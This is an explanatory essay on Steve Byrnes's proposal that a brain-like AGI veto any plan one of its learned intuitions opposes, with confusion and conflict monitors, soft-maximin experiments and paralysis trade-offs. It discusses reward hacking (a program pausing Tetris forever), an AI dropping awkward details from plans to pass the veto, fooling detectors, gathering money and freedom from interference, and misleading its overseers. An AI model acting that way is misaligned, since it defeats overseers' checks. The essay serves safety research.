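# Steve Byrnes's conservatism proposal for brain-like AI

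## The proposal and the model of the brain it assumes

In 2020, Steve Byrnes proposed a safety rule he called conservatism for brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn and decide using algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Under Byrnes's rule, the AI would reject any plan that conflicts with one of its learned intuitions. If no plan passed, it would do nothing or ask a person for help.

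Byrnes is a physicist who moved into AI safety research, and he studies the brain mainly for what it implies about controlling future AI. He proposed the idea in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, a short post published on 8 December 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. "Neocortex-like" was his term at the time for what he now calls brain-like, and the neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. He described the post as "half-baked speculation" and admits several times in it that he does not know what the next step would be.

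Byrnes starts with the example of a human assistant, Ahmed, who is generally trying to help his employer. Sometimes a situation confuses Ahmed, and sometimes he understands it well enough but feels torn about what to do. In both cases, his employer would want him to do only what he considers clearly good in all respects or, better, to stop and explain the pros and cons of each option. Byrnes wants an AGI to behave the same way.

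Ahmed needs no list of dangerous situations because he can tell from his own state of mind when to stop. Byrnes bets that engineers could recognise the equivalent states inside an AI fairly easily, even if finding out *what* the AI is puzzled or torn about needs breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. The example also assumes that Ahmed already means well. Byrnes acknowledges that his scheme similarly assumes the AI "(somehow)" starts out with intuitions roughly compatible with what its designers wanted. Conservatism is supposed to keep decent motives from going wrong, but some other method has to instil them.

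### Motives that come apart

An AI with decent motives could still go wrong if those motives conflict. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have a mix of learned motives rather than a single clean goal, much as a helpful person has many values, habits and norms. In ordinary situations, these motives mostly favour the same actions. But people want an AGI to come up with plans that nobody has thought of, and an AI that searches hard for high-scoring plans will sooner or later find some that one motive strongly favours and another strongly opposes.

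Part of the problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when someone optimises it hard. Byrnes's examples in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) include PlayFun, a game-playing program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that no principled line separates a clever solution from a loophole. Both meet the specification in a way the designer did not foresee, so a search powerful enough to find clever solutions will also find loopholes.

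The 2020 post opens by citing a related idea, "Model Splintering", which Stuart Armstrong, then an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written about that summer. In a later podcast episode, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explained that a model splinters when the features or concepts underlying an AI's goals break down. In his toy example, an AI learns from pictures of people. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it, every unsmiling face has "sad", and the AI's reward depends on which word a picture has. If the AI then gains the ability to change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy", and the original pictures don't show whether the reward was for the smile or the word.

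Such a picture is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the situations the AI learned from. A less capable system might reach one by accident, but a strong planner is more likely to, because unfamiliar situations are where a score can rise without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Goodhart's law and the out-of-distribution problem therefore tend to occur together.

Byrnes suggested to Armstrong that Ahmed's two feelings correlate, but only roughly, with two kinds of splintering. Surprise and confusion would tend to accompany a change in the AI's picture of the world, and feeling torn would tend to accompany a splintering of its reward function. The distinction matters for reading the 2020 post, because an AI could be in a very strange situation without any of its motives disagreeing. In that post, Byrnes proposes reacting to confusion and conflict but never mentions out-of-distribution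 detection, which he took up explicitly only in later work.

### How thoughts form and compete

To explain what "torn" would mean for a machine, Byrnes needs an account of how a brain makes decisions. He sketches one in the conservatism post and gives a fuller version in *My computational framework for the brain*, published earlier in 2020.

In Byrnes's account, the neocortex holds the world-model, the learned picture of how the world works. It starts out close to blank and, by learning to predict its own inputs, acquires a very large number of small predictive pieces, which he calls generative models. Each piece predicts, with some degree of confidence, which other pieces are active or which sensory signals are about to arrive. The piece for "is a bird" predicts with medium strength that the piece for "is flying" is active, and vice versa. Pieces that do not contradict each other can combine.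 "Purple" and "jar" can form a purple jar, and two events can form a sequence. Plans form in the same way, with the person's own actions among the pieces.

Thoughts become attractive through reward, which comes from older parts of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution equipped these parts with fixed responses to things like tastes, faces, spiders and pain. They have no concept of a debt or a loan shark. Yet someone who has lost a bet and cannot pay the loan shark feels terrible, so the feeling must somehow draw on what the neocortex has learned.

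In the 2020 model the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make much of that connection. They have a dense web of links to the frontal lobe, the part of the neocortex that handles plans and actions. Byrnes describes them as keeping a database. For each pattern of activity in the frontal lobe there is an entry with a reward prediction, an estimate of how much reward goes with that pattern. (Strictly, he says, the entry is a probability distribution over rewards. A single number will do for most of the argument.)

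The entries change through temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. TD learning corrects each prediction by comparing it with the one that follows, without waiting for the final outcome. In its textbook form the update is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the reward predicted from the present state s, r is whatever reward arrives on the way to the next state s′, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose that the thought of opening a drawer has a prediction of 2 and leads to the thought of warm feet, which has a prediction of 5. No reward has arrived yet, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The error is 3, and the prediction for opening the drawer rises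 to 2.3. After enough repetitions the early steps towards something good become attractive themselves. In the brain, on this account, the neurotransmitter dopamine carries the error signal.

The basal ganglia then use the database to bias activity in the neocortex towards patterns with higher reward predictions. Whether a thought wins out therefore depends on how accurate its predictions have been and how much reward it is predicted to bring. Byrnes notes that such a brain will be prone to wishful thinking, which he counts in the model's favour because people are prone to it too.

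In this model, the brain evaluates thoughts as they form and has no separate step for judging finished plans. That is why Byrnes can hope to make an AI cautious by changing how it combines reward predictions, so that one unfavorable prediction is enough to make a plan unappealing.

Less of this is established than the brisk presentation suggests. Byrnes says that the field is controversial and that the literature contains support for nearly all of his claims and for their opposites. In a later note on *My computational framework for the brain*, he told readers to assume that every mention of "reward" was wrong "in at least some respect". This is a problem for the conservatism post, which dates from the same year and relies on reward more than on anything else.

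The link between dopamine errors and learning in the basal ganglia is the most conventional part of the model. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* treats it as a widely held view. In the textbook, a region of the basal ganglia is the "actor", which selects movements, and the dopamine system is the "critic", whose error signals train the actor. Byrnes's database of predictions, by contrast, looks more like a critic, and it applies to thoughts in general as well as to movements.

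His claim that the cortex learns from scratch divides researchers more sharply. By his rough count, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably reject the claim. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Its supporting evidence includes a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution built detailed instructions into those regions, while the cortex learns. The finding has no bearing on how a brain stores or combines reward predictions, which is the part of the model that conservatism depends on.

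The proposal could still work even if a fair amount of its neuroscience is wrong. Byrnes suspects that human brains combine reward predictions in a more complicated way than his post describes, but he says an AGI could still work in the simple way because its programmers decide how to build it. If he is wrong about the brain, he does lose a reason to expect future AI to have this structure.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as a not-yet-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a model of its world and uses it to plan for reward. He thinks its safety problems are more like those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games and video games in this way, than those of large language models, whose abilities in his view come mostly from imitating human text. When a commenter asked why the 2020 rule should apply only to neocortex-like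 systems, and not to any reinforcement learner with several value functions, Byrnes, who had written it for the architecture he knew, answered that he had not thought about it.

### Why the predictions belong to pieces

What follows depends mainly on how the model handles thoughts made of many parts. Byrnes's example is the thought "I will put on a sock", which includes hand and foot motions, a model of how a sock stretches, the idea of finding the sock in the drawer, and the expectation that the foot will be less cold afterwards. This raises the question of where in the database the reward prediction for the whole thought is located.

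Byrnes argues that the brain cannot store a single prediction for a whole thought, because the whole thought has never occurred before. For example, nobody has previously put on this particular sock in this particular place with this particular song stuck in their head. But the pieces of the thought, such as hands, drawers and cold feet, have come up thousands of times, so each has had plenty of chances to acquire a prediction. The brain must therefore store predictions for the pieces and somehow combine them into the one overall figure that drives behaviour.

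If every plan is new as a whole, an AI cannot use a plan's novelty as a warning sign, because it would then stop even when putting on a sock. It needs a signal that distinguishes putting on a sock from doing something terrible. One candidate, based on the model, is whether the verdicts on the plan's pieces agree.

The argument rules out the crude test of whether exactly this has happened before, but a detector could still measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Armstrong, on AXRP, puts all such changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a revolution in the basic concepts of physics. A detector that measured where a change falls on that continuum could accept the sock and still react to the revolution in physics.

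Byrnes also concludes too quickly that the brain "just has to be that way". A neural network can assign a single value to a new situation by generalising from similar ones, as MuZero does whenever it evaluates a new board position. A brain-like AGI with that kind of evaluator could easily score a new plan as a whole, and the total would not show any disagreement among the scores of its parts. Designers would therefore have to choose to have the parts evaluated separately, and then protect that feature.

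Byrnes's later terminology is somewhat closer to the idea of trained evaluators. He now distinguishes a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, from a steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places Thought Assessors between them. Asterisk describes these as learned circuits, probably located mainly in and around the striatum (a large part of the basal ganglia), that each take in the current thought and predict one response of the steering subsystem. One might predict goosebumps and another crying. Another predicts valence, roughly how good or bad the thought is overall, which is the closest match for the combined reward prediction in the 2020 post.

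In an AGI, the designers would choose which qualities the assessors score, and honesty and helpfulness are obvious candidates. The later scheme matches the older terms only loosely here. In the 2020 version, a plan receives many evaluations because it has many pieces, each with its own history of reward, whereas in the later scheme several assessors score the same thought on different qualities. For a plan to deceive someone, the "intuition that objects" would be a piece such as "I am deceiving my supervisor" with a strongly negative reward prediction in the 2020 version, and a low score from the honesty assessor in the later scheme.

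## Detecting inner conflict and giving every intuition a veto

Ahmed can say when he is confused or torn. To get the same behaviour from an AI, Byrnes has to specify what those two states would look like inside the algorithm.

### Confusion and conflict

*Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* describes an AI as confused when two trusted pieces of its world-model make incompatible predictions about the same situation, such as that a door is locked and that it is open. A piece becomes trusted by making many correct predictions. The process that normally fits pieces together cannot combine these two into one picture, and it can't easily switch either one off. A detector would check for this failure to settle.

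An AI is conflicted when the pieces of a plan fit together as a description of events, but at least one piece has a very high reward prediction and at least one has a very negative one. Byrnes's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The plan to divert it activates both "I will save lives" and "I will take an action that directly causes someone to die". A detector would monitor which pieces the AI is combining and which reward predictions it looks up for them, and would flag any plan with both extremes. Byrnes agreed with a commenter's suggestion that confusion is about updating beliefs and conflict is about choosing actions.

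Byrnes expects detecting a conflict to be easier than understanding it, because neither detector depends on what the pieces of a plan mean. If one piece has a value of +10 and another −6, the plan contains a conflict, whatever it is about. Understanding the conflict would require interpreting pieces that the AI learned for itself and that have no labels.

This seems right for an architecture in which every piece has its own entry. But an alarm that can't distinguish trolley problems from tax returns also can't show whether the problem is serious. Confusion might signal an ontological crisis, a change in the AI's basic concepts that leaves its goals without a clear meaning, or it might mean that the AI has misunderstood some detail of how proteins move. Byrnes suggests marking the safety-critical parts of the world-model, such as "corrections from my supervisor" and "my own programming", and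 pausing the AI or suppressing the thought only when a major confusion involves them. However, finding those parts requires some of the interpretability that the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

Byrnes considers conflict more important than confusion, though he does not really argue for this. He admits that he is not sure what to do after a confusion alarm, whereas the obvious response to a conflict alarm is to drop the plan. Another reason to agree with him is that a confusion detector would not go off if an AI understood its situation well but still found a terrible plan attractive.

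### Four signs of an edge case

By 2022 Byrnes was writing about Thought Assessors, and he was looking for something broader than confusion and conflict. He wanted to detect edge cases, out-of-distribution situations in which the AI's learned preferences become ill-defined or contradict each other. He was "cautiously optimistic" that a simple monitoring program could do this, and he listed four possible signs:

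- **An assessor's estimate has a wide variance.** An assessor can predict a range of scores instead of a single number, and a wide range indicates uncertainty.
- **The assessors diverge in new ways.** If the scores for honesty and helpfulness have nearly always risen and fallen together, a plan that scores high on one and low on the other is suspicious.
- **The reward prediction error keeps changing sign.** The plan looks better than expected, then worse, then better again, as the AI attends to different aspects of it. This is the closest match to feeling torn.
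- **The world-model settles into a state with very low prior probability.** The AI's best picture of what is going on is one that it would have considered very unlikely beforehand. Byrnes reads this as confusion.

Low prior probability is the most direct sign of unfamiliarity, but it is not quite the same as the confusion in the 2020 post, which involves disagreement between trusted pieces. An elephant in the kitchen is very improbable, yet no two trusted pieces need disagree about whether it is there. A new divergence among the assessors is also a sign of unfamiliarity, because the monitor compares the current pattern of scores with past ones. The monitor would miss a strange situation that produced the usual pattern of scores.

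Wide variance is harder to interpret. It may mean that the assessor has had few similar cases to learn from, or that the situation is a familiar gamble, such as a coin toss for a large prize. An assessor can also make a wrong prediction with narrow variance about something unlike its training examples, which is when a warning would be most useful. The changing sign of the prediction error is barely related to unfamiliarity, since a person can face the same dilemma every week for years and still feel torn.

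Another difference is that the conservative option Byrnes described in 2022 depends on the detector, whereas the main version of the 2020 rule doesn't need one. In the 2022 option, an alarm forces the valence of the current thought to be negative, so the AI treats the thought as bad.

### The veto rule

That version relies on the fact that programmers can decide how an AGI combines the reward predictions of a plan's pieces. Byrnes describes a continuum of scoring rules, with these three as landmarks (RP stands for reward prediction):

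RP(plan) = min(RP of each piece)

RP(plan) = mean(RP of each piece)

RP(plan) = max(RP of each piece)

Under the minimum rule, a plan is attractive only if all of the AI's relevant intuitions support it, while under the maximum rule one strongly favorable intuition is enough. Byrnes calls these the most conservative and most aggressive ends of a spectrum, and he suspects that people weight their intuitions more evenly.

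Byrnes gave his best argument for the minimum end in the comments. He is somewhat hopeful that designers can give an AGI a snap negative reaction to the thought of deceiving its operator. But the AGI will have many other motives, and some will sometimes favour deception. If the AGI weighs its motives against each other, designers have to make sure that the other motives never outweigh that reaction, in any situation the AGI might think of. Giving every negative reaction a veto looks easier.

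The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Byrnes. An AI is considering four plans. Plan A is a routine job, plan B is to tile the universe with hedonium, plan C is a useful job with one slightly unpleasant part, and plan D is harmful as a whole, although none of its pieces looks bad. Hedonium is a hypothetical material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of matter. Tiling the universe with it would mean converting everything within reach, including people and their homes. Byrnes uses plan B as his example of a weird idea that an AI would love according to some of its values and hate according to others.

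| Plan | Scores of the pieces | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine job | +2, +1, +1 | +1 | +1.3 | +2 |
| B: hedonium | +10, +8, −6 | −6 | +4 | +10 |
| C: useful, slightly unpleasant | +6, +4, −1 | −1 | +3 | +6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: harmful only as a whole | +3, +3, +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Among the plans other than D, an AI that uses the mean or the maximum chooses B, and one that uses the minimum chooses A. The AI that uses the minimum doesn't need to notice that B involves a conflict, because it just takes −6 as B's score. If A is unavailable, it does nothing, since it scores C at −1 and inaction at 0, and so it gives up a good deal of value to avoid something slightly unpleasant.

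With D on the list, the AI that uses the minimum chooses D. Suppose the plan is to clean a floor thoroughly with bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner. Cleaning floors is good, and the AI has had good results with each product, but mixing them produces toxic gas. The veto works only if the AI foresees the gas, because then the thought of poisoning someone is one of the pieces and has its own negative score. The rule therefore protects only against harms that the AI both foresees and dislikes.

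The minimum formula is also stricter than Byrnes's verbal description, in which a plan becomes unappealing if any intuition suggests that it is *bad*. Under the formula, one neutral piece is enough to hold a plan back. If the drawer in the sock example has a reward prediction of 0, the plan of putting on a sock scores at most 0 and cannot beat doing nothing. One repair would be to reject only plans with a clearly negative piece and rank the rest by their mean reward prediction. Where to set that threshold is one of the scheme's open problems.

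The minimum rule also favors a vague plan over the same plan worked out in detail, because adding a piece to a plan can lower its minimum but never raise it. An AI might learn to leave awkward details out of its thoughts, when a cautious designer would want it to consider them.

Byrnes also offers an alternative that does use the conflict detector. When it fires, the system pauses the AI, suppresses one side of the conflict and shows people the resulting thought. It then rewinds the AI and repeats this with the other side suppressed. People choose the result they prefer, and the system strongly updates the reward predictions to match. This would resolve the conflict as well as avoid it, but it requires tools good enough to read the AI's thoughts.

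### Pressure towards one verdict

The veto requires pieces that disagree for long enough to be counted. In an appendix to the 2020 post, Byrnes doubts that human brains work this way.

Byrnes starts from the observation that nobody can imagine a falling stationary rock, because "falling" and "stationary" make contradictory predictions. His best guess is that the brain likewise requires all the pieces of a thought to agree on how much reward to expect. If two pieces fit together as a description but differ in reward, the brain takes the fit as evidence that their rewards should match too. The expected reward then falls a little for the well-liked piece and rises a little for the disliked one. He invites readers to picture Hitler being kind to his dog and to notice that they think slightly less badly of Hitler, or slightly worse of dog lovers. He thinks the same process produces the halo effect,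 in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities look better.

Byrnes reports that he cannot hold both sides of the trolley problem in mind at once. His thoughts alternate between "killing is bad" and "saving lives is good". On his account, reward depends on what a person is thinking, not on the situation itself, so each thought can keep predicting its own reward correctly. Thinking about the death feels bad and thinking about the rescue feels good, so his thoughts never settle on one judgment.

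This design first struck Byrnes as "utterly insane", since plans can obviously have both good and bad aspects. But he can also see a case for it. If there is only one reward signal, each piece of a thought either predicts that signal correctly or does not, and learning should make the predictions converge. He adds that brain features he finds stupid tend to look necessary to him later.

He replies that catching conflict and acting conservatively should still work in an AI that seeks consensus, but he is "not 100% sure" and does not explain how. Detecting conflict could remain possible, because the switching back and forth is itself observable and would show up as the changing sign of the prediction error in the 2022 list. The minimum rule seems more likely to fail. While the AI is thinking about the lives it will save, every piece of its current thought may have a positive score, so the minimum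 would be positive too. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the AI remember the worst score the plan received at any point in the deliberation.

Gradual erosion of the AI's objections could be worse. If the score for "I am deceiving my supervisor" rises a little each time the thought appears in an otherwise attractive plan, an AI that keeps returning to such plans may object to deception less and less. Programmers could avoid this by building an AI that aggregates scores without pushing them towards agreement. Byrnes thinks this is possible, but he also suspects that the push might be necessary, which would rule this option out.

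### Softer rules

By 2022 Byrnes no longer recommended a strict minimum. He still thought adding up the assessors' raw scores was probably a bad idea, because a plan could score catastrophically on all but one of the safety assessors and make up for it with an astronomical score on the last. He imagined instead that the AI would add up the scores after putting each through a function with strongly diminishing returns or requiring it to pass a threshold of acceptability. He said he had little knowledge or opinion about the details.

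Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested rules of this kind and cited Byrnes's 2020 post as one source for their principle of conservatism. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst score is highest, which is what an AI does under the minimum rule. A soft maximin rule gives bad scores extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Their most successful version, called SFELLA, transforms each score x as follows and then adds up the results:

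f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while the penalty for losses grows exponentially. In the illustration above, the formula gives about +2.5 for the routine job (A), +1.8 for the useful but slightly unpleasant one (B) and −398 for hedonium. An AI using it would still choose A over B, but if A were unavailable it would do B rather than sit idle. Plan D gets about +4.2 and still wins, because softening the rule does not help when no piece objects.

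The researchers ran their main comparison in four small grid worlds. In each one, an agent had a primary objective, such as reaching a goal quickly, and an alignment objective that penalised side effects. In two worlds, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and risked dropping one if it carried two at a time. Dropped bottles broke in BreakableBottles, but the agent could pick them up again in UnbreakableBottles. In Sokoban, the agent had to move a box out of its way, and could either push it into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a longer route that kept the move reversible. In Doors, the agent could take a short cut but was supposed to close the doors behind it.

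The baseline was a thresholded method by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, in which the agent first brings the alignment objective up to a set level and only then pursues the primary one. Smith and colleagues also tested an agent that added up its two scores. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100, and the researchers repeated this process 100 times. They graded the agents on a performance measure that was hidden from the agents. The table gives the mean scores during learning and afterwards, in that order.

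| Task | SFELLA | Threshold baseline | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 / 36.00 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 1.48 / 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 / 43.64 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 28.76 / 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 / 43.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | −0.47 / 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 / 4.36 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −14.97 / −4.00 |

During learning, SFELLA did better than the baseline on three of the four tasks, but by a large margin only on BreakableBottles, where the baseline agent sometimes got stuck holding two bottles. The paper's abstract says SFELLA reached the same optimal performance after learning, which is true of three tasks but not of Sokoban, where it finished at 4.36 against the baseline's 40. The plain sum did slightly better than the others on the task where the agent could undo its mistakes and clearly worse than the baseline on the other three, which fits Byrnes's objection to adding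 up.

The Sokoban failure seems to have been a matter of scale. When Smith and colleagues made the alignment penalty ten times larger, SFELLA also reached 40. A soft rule trades scores off against each other, so the result depends on how heavily a broken bottle is penalized compared with a late delivery. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (RL is reinforcement learning), Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe setting these relative scales as a key problem. A veto based only on whether a score is negative is cruder, but it avoids much of this problem because multiplying a score by ten does not change its sign.

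Where an AI applies the transformation also matters. In the main experiments, the agents transformed their learned estimates of future reward when choosing an action. In an earlier workshop paper, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) also tried transforming the rewards themselves before learning, and SFELLA's advantage on BreakableBottles disappeared. Byrnes's rule operates on learned predictions, so it resembles the version that did better.

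A further experiment showed that too much caution can make agents miss large gains. Agents had to maintain supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. An older loss-averse rule called MORE limits how much any gain can count, and agents using it largely ignored the gold even when it became very valuable. At the highest gold value, SFELLA agents spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 40 for MORE agents, and ended up with only slightly less food and drink.

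These experiments tested scoring rules in toy worlds, where agents with two or three hand-written objectives moved around a handful of squares. A brain-like AGI would have a vast number of learned pieces, with reward predictions that might be wrong, and would invent its own plans. The experiments do not test whether a hard or soft veto would restrain such a system.

In the comments on *A brief review*, Byrnes asked Smith and colleagues whether their method was really multi-objective. If V is the list of separate scores and S is the rule that combines them, one could say the agent is doing ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V). They replied that the label was partly a matter of semantics, but that their agents learned a separate value for each objective and combined the values only when choosing an action. They would have accepted his description if they had combined the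 rewards before learning.

Byrnes's own reasons for keeping the scores separate are that people can inspect V and can change S while the system is running. Neither reason depends on the label. He thinks brains do something like changing S when hunger raises the appeal of a plan to eat and nausea lowers it. If an AI learned only the combined score, people could neither inspect V nor change S, and designers could not add a veto later because there would be no separate objections to count.

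## What happens when no plan passes, and how the scheme could fail

Because a veto only rules plans out, Byrnes also has to say what the AI should do when it has vetoed every plan it can think of. He has offered several answers since 2020.

### Searching, stopping and asking

In April 2021, Byrnes used the trolley problem to explain the behavior he wanted. An AI that dislikes both options should keep brainstorming ways to stop the trolley and save everyone. If it finds nothing acceptable, it should do nothing.

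An AI won't automatically find inaction acceptable. In a trolley problem, for example, an AI that cares about the people on the track may hate doing nothing as much as it hates diverting the trolley. Byrnes therefore wants programmers to write inaction into the source code as a default that is acceptable whenever every other option fails. He chose inaction because an AI that does nothing will "definitely not cause an irreversible global catastrophe".

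Byrnes would rather the AI got help from people. In the 2020 version, people could look at each side of a conflict and pick the one they preferred. In 2022 he sketched a cruder procedure. When the AI reaches an edge case, a monitoring program shuts it down and prints out its neural activity and its Thought Assessors' scores. Programmers then work out what the AI was thinking about and assign the thought a value by hand. Byrnes called this example slightly silly. He doubts that people would have the speed, the staff or the interpretability tools to keep up with the edge cases. When an image classifier is unsure about a picture, a simple program can show the picture to a person, but an AGI's thoughts may be much harder to display.

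Ahmed, the human assistant, needs no monitor, because he wants to ask his supervisor. An AI with the same wish could use its full intelligence to explain the problem, and could learn when its supervisor likes to be interrupted. But the wish to ask is itself a learned motive with edge cases, so this version of conservatism depends on the kind of thing it was supposed to protect people from if misdirected. Byrnes wonders what such an AI would do if its supervisor were drunk, confused or dead, or if it could get the answer it wanted by asking a leading question.

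The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He has argued that an AI that wants to be helpful would also want to correct its own preferences in ways people would like, so small errors would shrink. Byrnes doubts this. If the AI's idea of what it means for someone to want something drifts, or its inclination to check itself weakens, he sees nothing that would reverse the change. He describes himself as uncertain but leaning pessimistic.

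The two approaches could work together. A simple detector could stop the AI whether or not it wanted to stop, and the AI could then explain the problem, though its explanation might mislead people.

### Inaction as a choice

A commenter objected in 2021 that a real-time control system has no neutral option. It must output a decision many times a second, and every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm. In his view, a properly engineered system facing the trolley problem would minimise expected harm by pulling the lever to switch to the track with one person on it. He called freezing a bug because it would kill everyone on the other track.

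Byrnes replied that minimising expected harm is a very dangerous principle for an AGI. If "harm" means death or injury, the AI has a reason to imprison everyone in underground bunkers with padded walls. He accepted that an AI that freezes while running a train could be dangerous, but he considers this an everyday danger rather than a global catastrophe. People can avoid it by having a simpler system run the train. An electric grid is a harder case, because stopping a cascading blackout might require both original thinking and a split-second decision. Byrnes would leave people in charge of the grid for now and use cautious AGIs to help work out what to do later.

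The commenter answered that people most need AGI to keep them alive as long as possible, and that a system doing this would constantly face options that all cause some harm. This seems a more serious limit than the train example. Most medical treatment has side effects, and a strict veto could block an operation because it requires cutting someone open. Byrnes's defence works best for research and design, where a delay usually does little harm.

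Stopping in the middle of a task can also be harmful. An AI that freezes halfway through moving a hospital to a new power supply may leave the hospital worse off than if it had never started. The safe default would be to restore the old supply, but that is also a plan, and it might conflict with one of the AI's intuitions.

Another commenter, on *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, suggested that the AI should fall back on keeping its options open while it gathers information and talks to others. He acknowledged that people might not yet trust an AI to do this. Byrnes said that was his main concern too, and he agreed that freezing forever would be a bad strategy for AGIs, as it is for people. The worry is reasonable, because an AI can keep its options open by acquiring money, computing power and freedom from interference.

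Recent work on AI agents has looked for a middle course. In *SafeCommit* (2026), a controller lets an agent act only if the action is safe under every possibility the controller still treats as plausible. Otherwise the agent gathers information or, if no way of doing so looks useful enough, defers, escalates or abstains. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a way to train this kind of judgment in language-model agents. The researchers copy the environment at a decision point, try each option, such as acting or asking, for one turn, then let the same agent continue to see which choice turns out best. Nobody can copy the real world like this before an irreversible decision, so such an agent would have to learn its caution in simulation.

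### Paralysis and the dial

Byrnes accepts an AGI that sometimes freezes. It would be useless in an emergency but could still invent technologies and help design a safer successor. He worries more about an AGI that always freezes, because its developers would presumably turn its caution down until it started doing useful things. The remaining caution might not be enough to protect anyone.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that every piece of a plan is harmless, but the AI wrongly gives each piece a negative score 2% of the time, independently of the others. A 10-piece plan then passes 82% of the time, and a 50-piece plan only 36%. Developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.4% to get the longer plan back to 82%.

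Trying more plans may not make up for a 36% pass rate, because different plans for the same job usually share pieces. An AI that wrongly objects to spending money, for example, will reject every plan that involves buying equipment. If plans passed or failed independently, the AI would find one that passed after about three attempts on average, and the pass rate might be tolerable. Developers could tell the AI to ignore mild objections, but some of those objections would be correct.

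Byrnes thinks that trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable, with or without conservatism. People can always make an AGI faster, more powerful and less safe by taking humans out of the loop. For example, they can let it run without pausing to test it, carry out plans that nobody understands, or use the internet without restrictions. Developers' desire to keep control of their AI helps, but Byrnes doubts that it is enough in a competitive world. He hopes that governance researchers will find a way for developers to coordinate. He also says that some ways of trading capability for safety would be useless, such as giving up nearly all of an AI's capability for a tiny gain in safety, and that he doesn't know whether conservatism is one of them.

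The AI's degree of conservatism could change over time. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes an agent that plans for a wide range of possible environments while it knows little, and narrows the range as it learns. This could reduce paralysis caused by ignorance, but it would help less when values conflict, because an AI can know everything about a trolley problem and still object to both options.

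How readily the AI asks for help can also be adjusted. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, points out that an agent that asks whenever its confidence drops is no longer autonomous. A slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can undo it, but unacceptable if it can't. Byrnes's minimum rule doesn't account for this difference unless one of the AI's intuitions happens to object to irreversible actions.

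### When every intuition misses

In 2021, Byrnes raised another worry about the veto. If an AI has 50 motives, each with its own edge cases, those edge cases might all overlap somewhere.

Suppose, again for illustration, that five intuitions should object to any bad plan and that each misses 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss one bad plan in 100,000, so an AI that searches through a million bad plans will find about ten that pass. If the five also share a blind spot that covers 1% of bad plans, about 10,000 will pass. Adding more intuitions would quickly make it rare for all of them to miss independently, but it would not help with a blind spot that they all share.

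Shared errors seem likely because all the intuitions rely on the same world-model. One gap in that model, such as missing information about the toxic gas in the cleaning example, would disable every objection at once. The AI also searches for plans that score well rather than picking them at random, and a bad plan scores well precisely when the intuitions that should have counted against it have failed.

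Byrnes was nevertheless optimistic, though he added that he could be wrong. He expected an AGI with human-like learning algorithms to develop human-like concepts and generalise from them as humans do. He also thought that killing everyone would take a "rather egregious misunderstanding" of what people find acceptable. That second reason is stronger for an obvious massacre than for a plan whose harm builds up slowly or depends on a technology nobody has seen before.

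We can't settle this with arithmetic, because nobody knows the real error rates. One commenter complained that he had never seen a formal argument linking a given amount of optimization to a given chance of trouble from Goodhart's law. He expected even the weakest optimization to cause trouble, but he understood Christiano to believe that people could do a lot to correct a system before disaster.

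### Values, detectors and tampering

The veto also works only if the AI has learned the right dislikes, such as an aversion to deceiving people. The most obvious method, according to Byrnes, is to show the AI videos that people have labelled. But from a video of Alice deceiving Bob, the AI learns about Alice, and Byrnes wants it to object to the thought "*I* am deceiving Bob". He calls this gap the first-person problem. He was stuck on it in April 2021, and later wrote a series of posts partly to solve it, but ended with a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

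The alternative is to let the AI act and label its actions. That is risky in itself, and the labels can't distinguish being dishonest from getting caught. Byrnes suggests that conservatism might help a little. If the AI learned both to be honest and to avoid getting caught, rejecting any plan that conflicts with either motive might be good enough.

The detectors could fail too. Byrnes warns that any difference between what they measure and what people mean by conflict or confusion is a risk. A detector might react to harmless hesitation and miss a conflict that the AI resolves too quickly.

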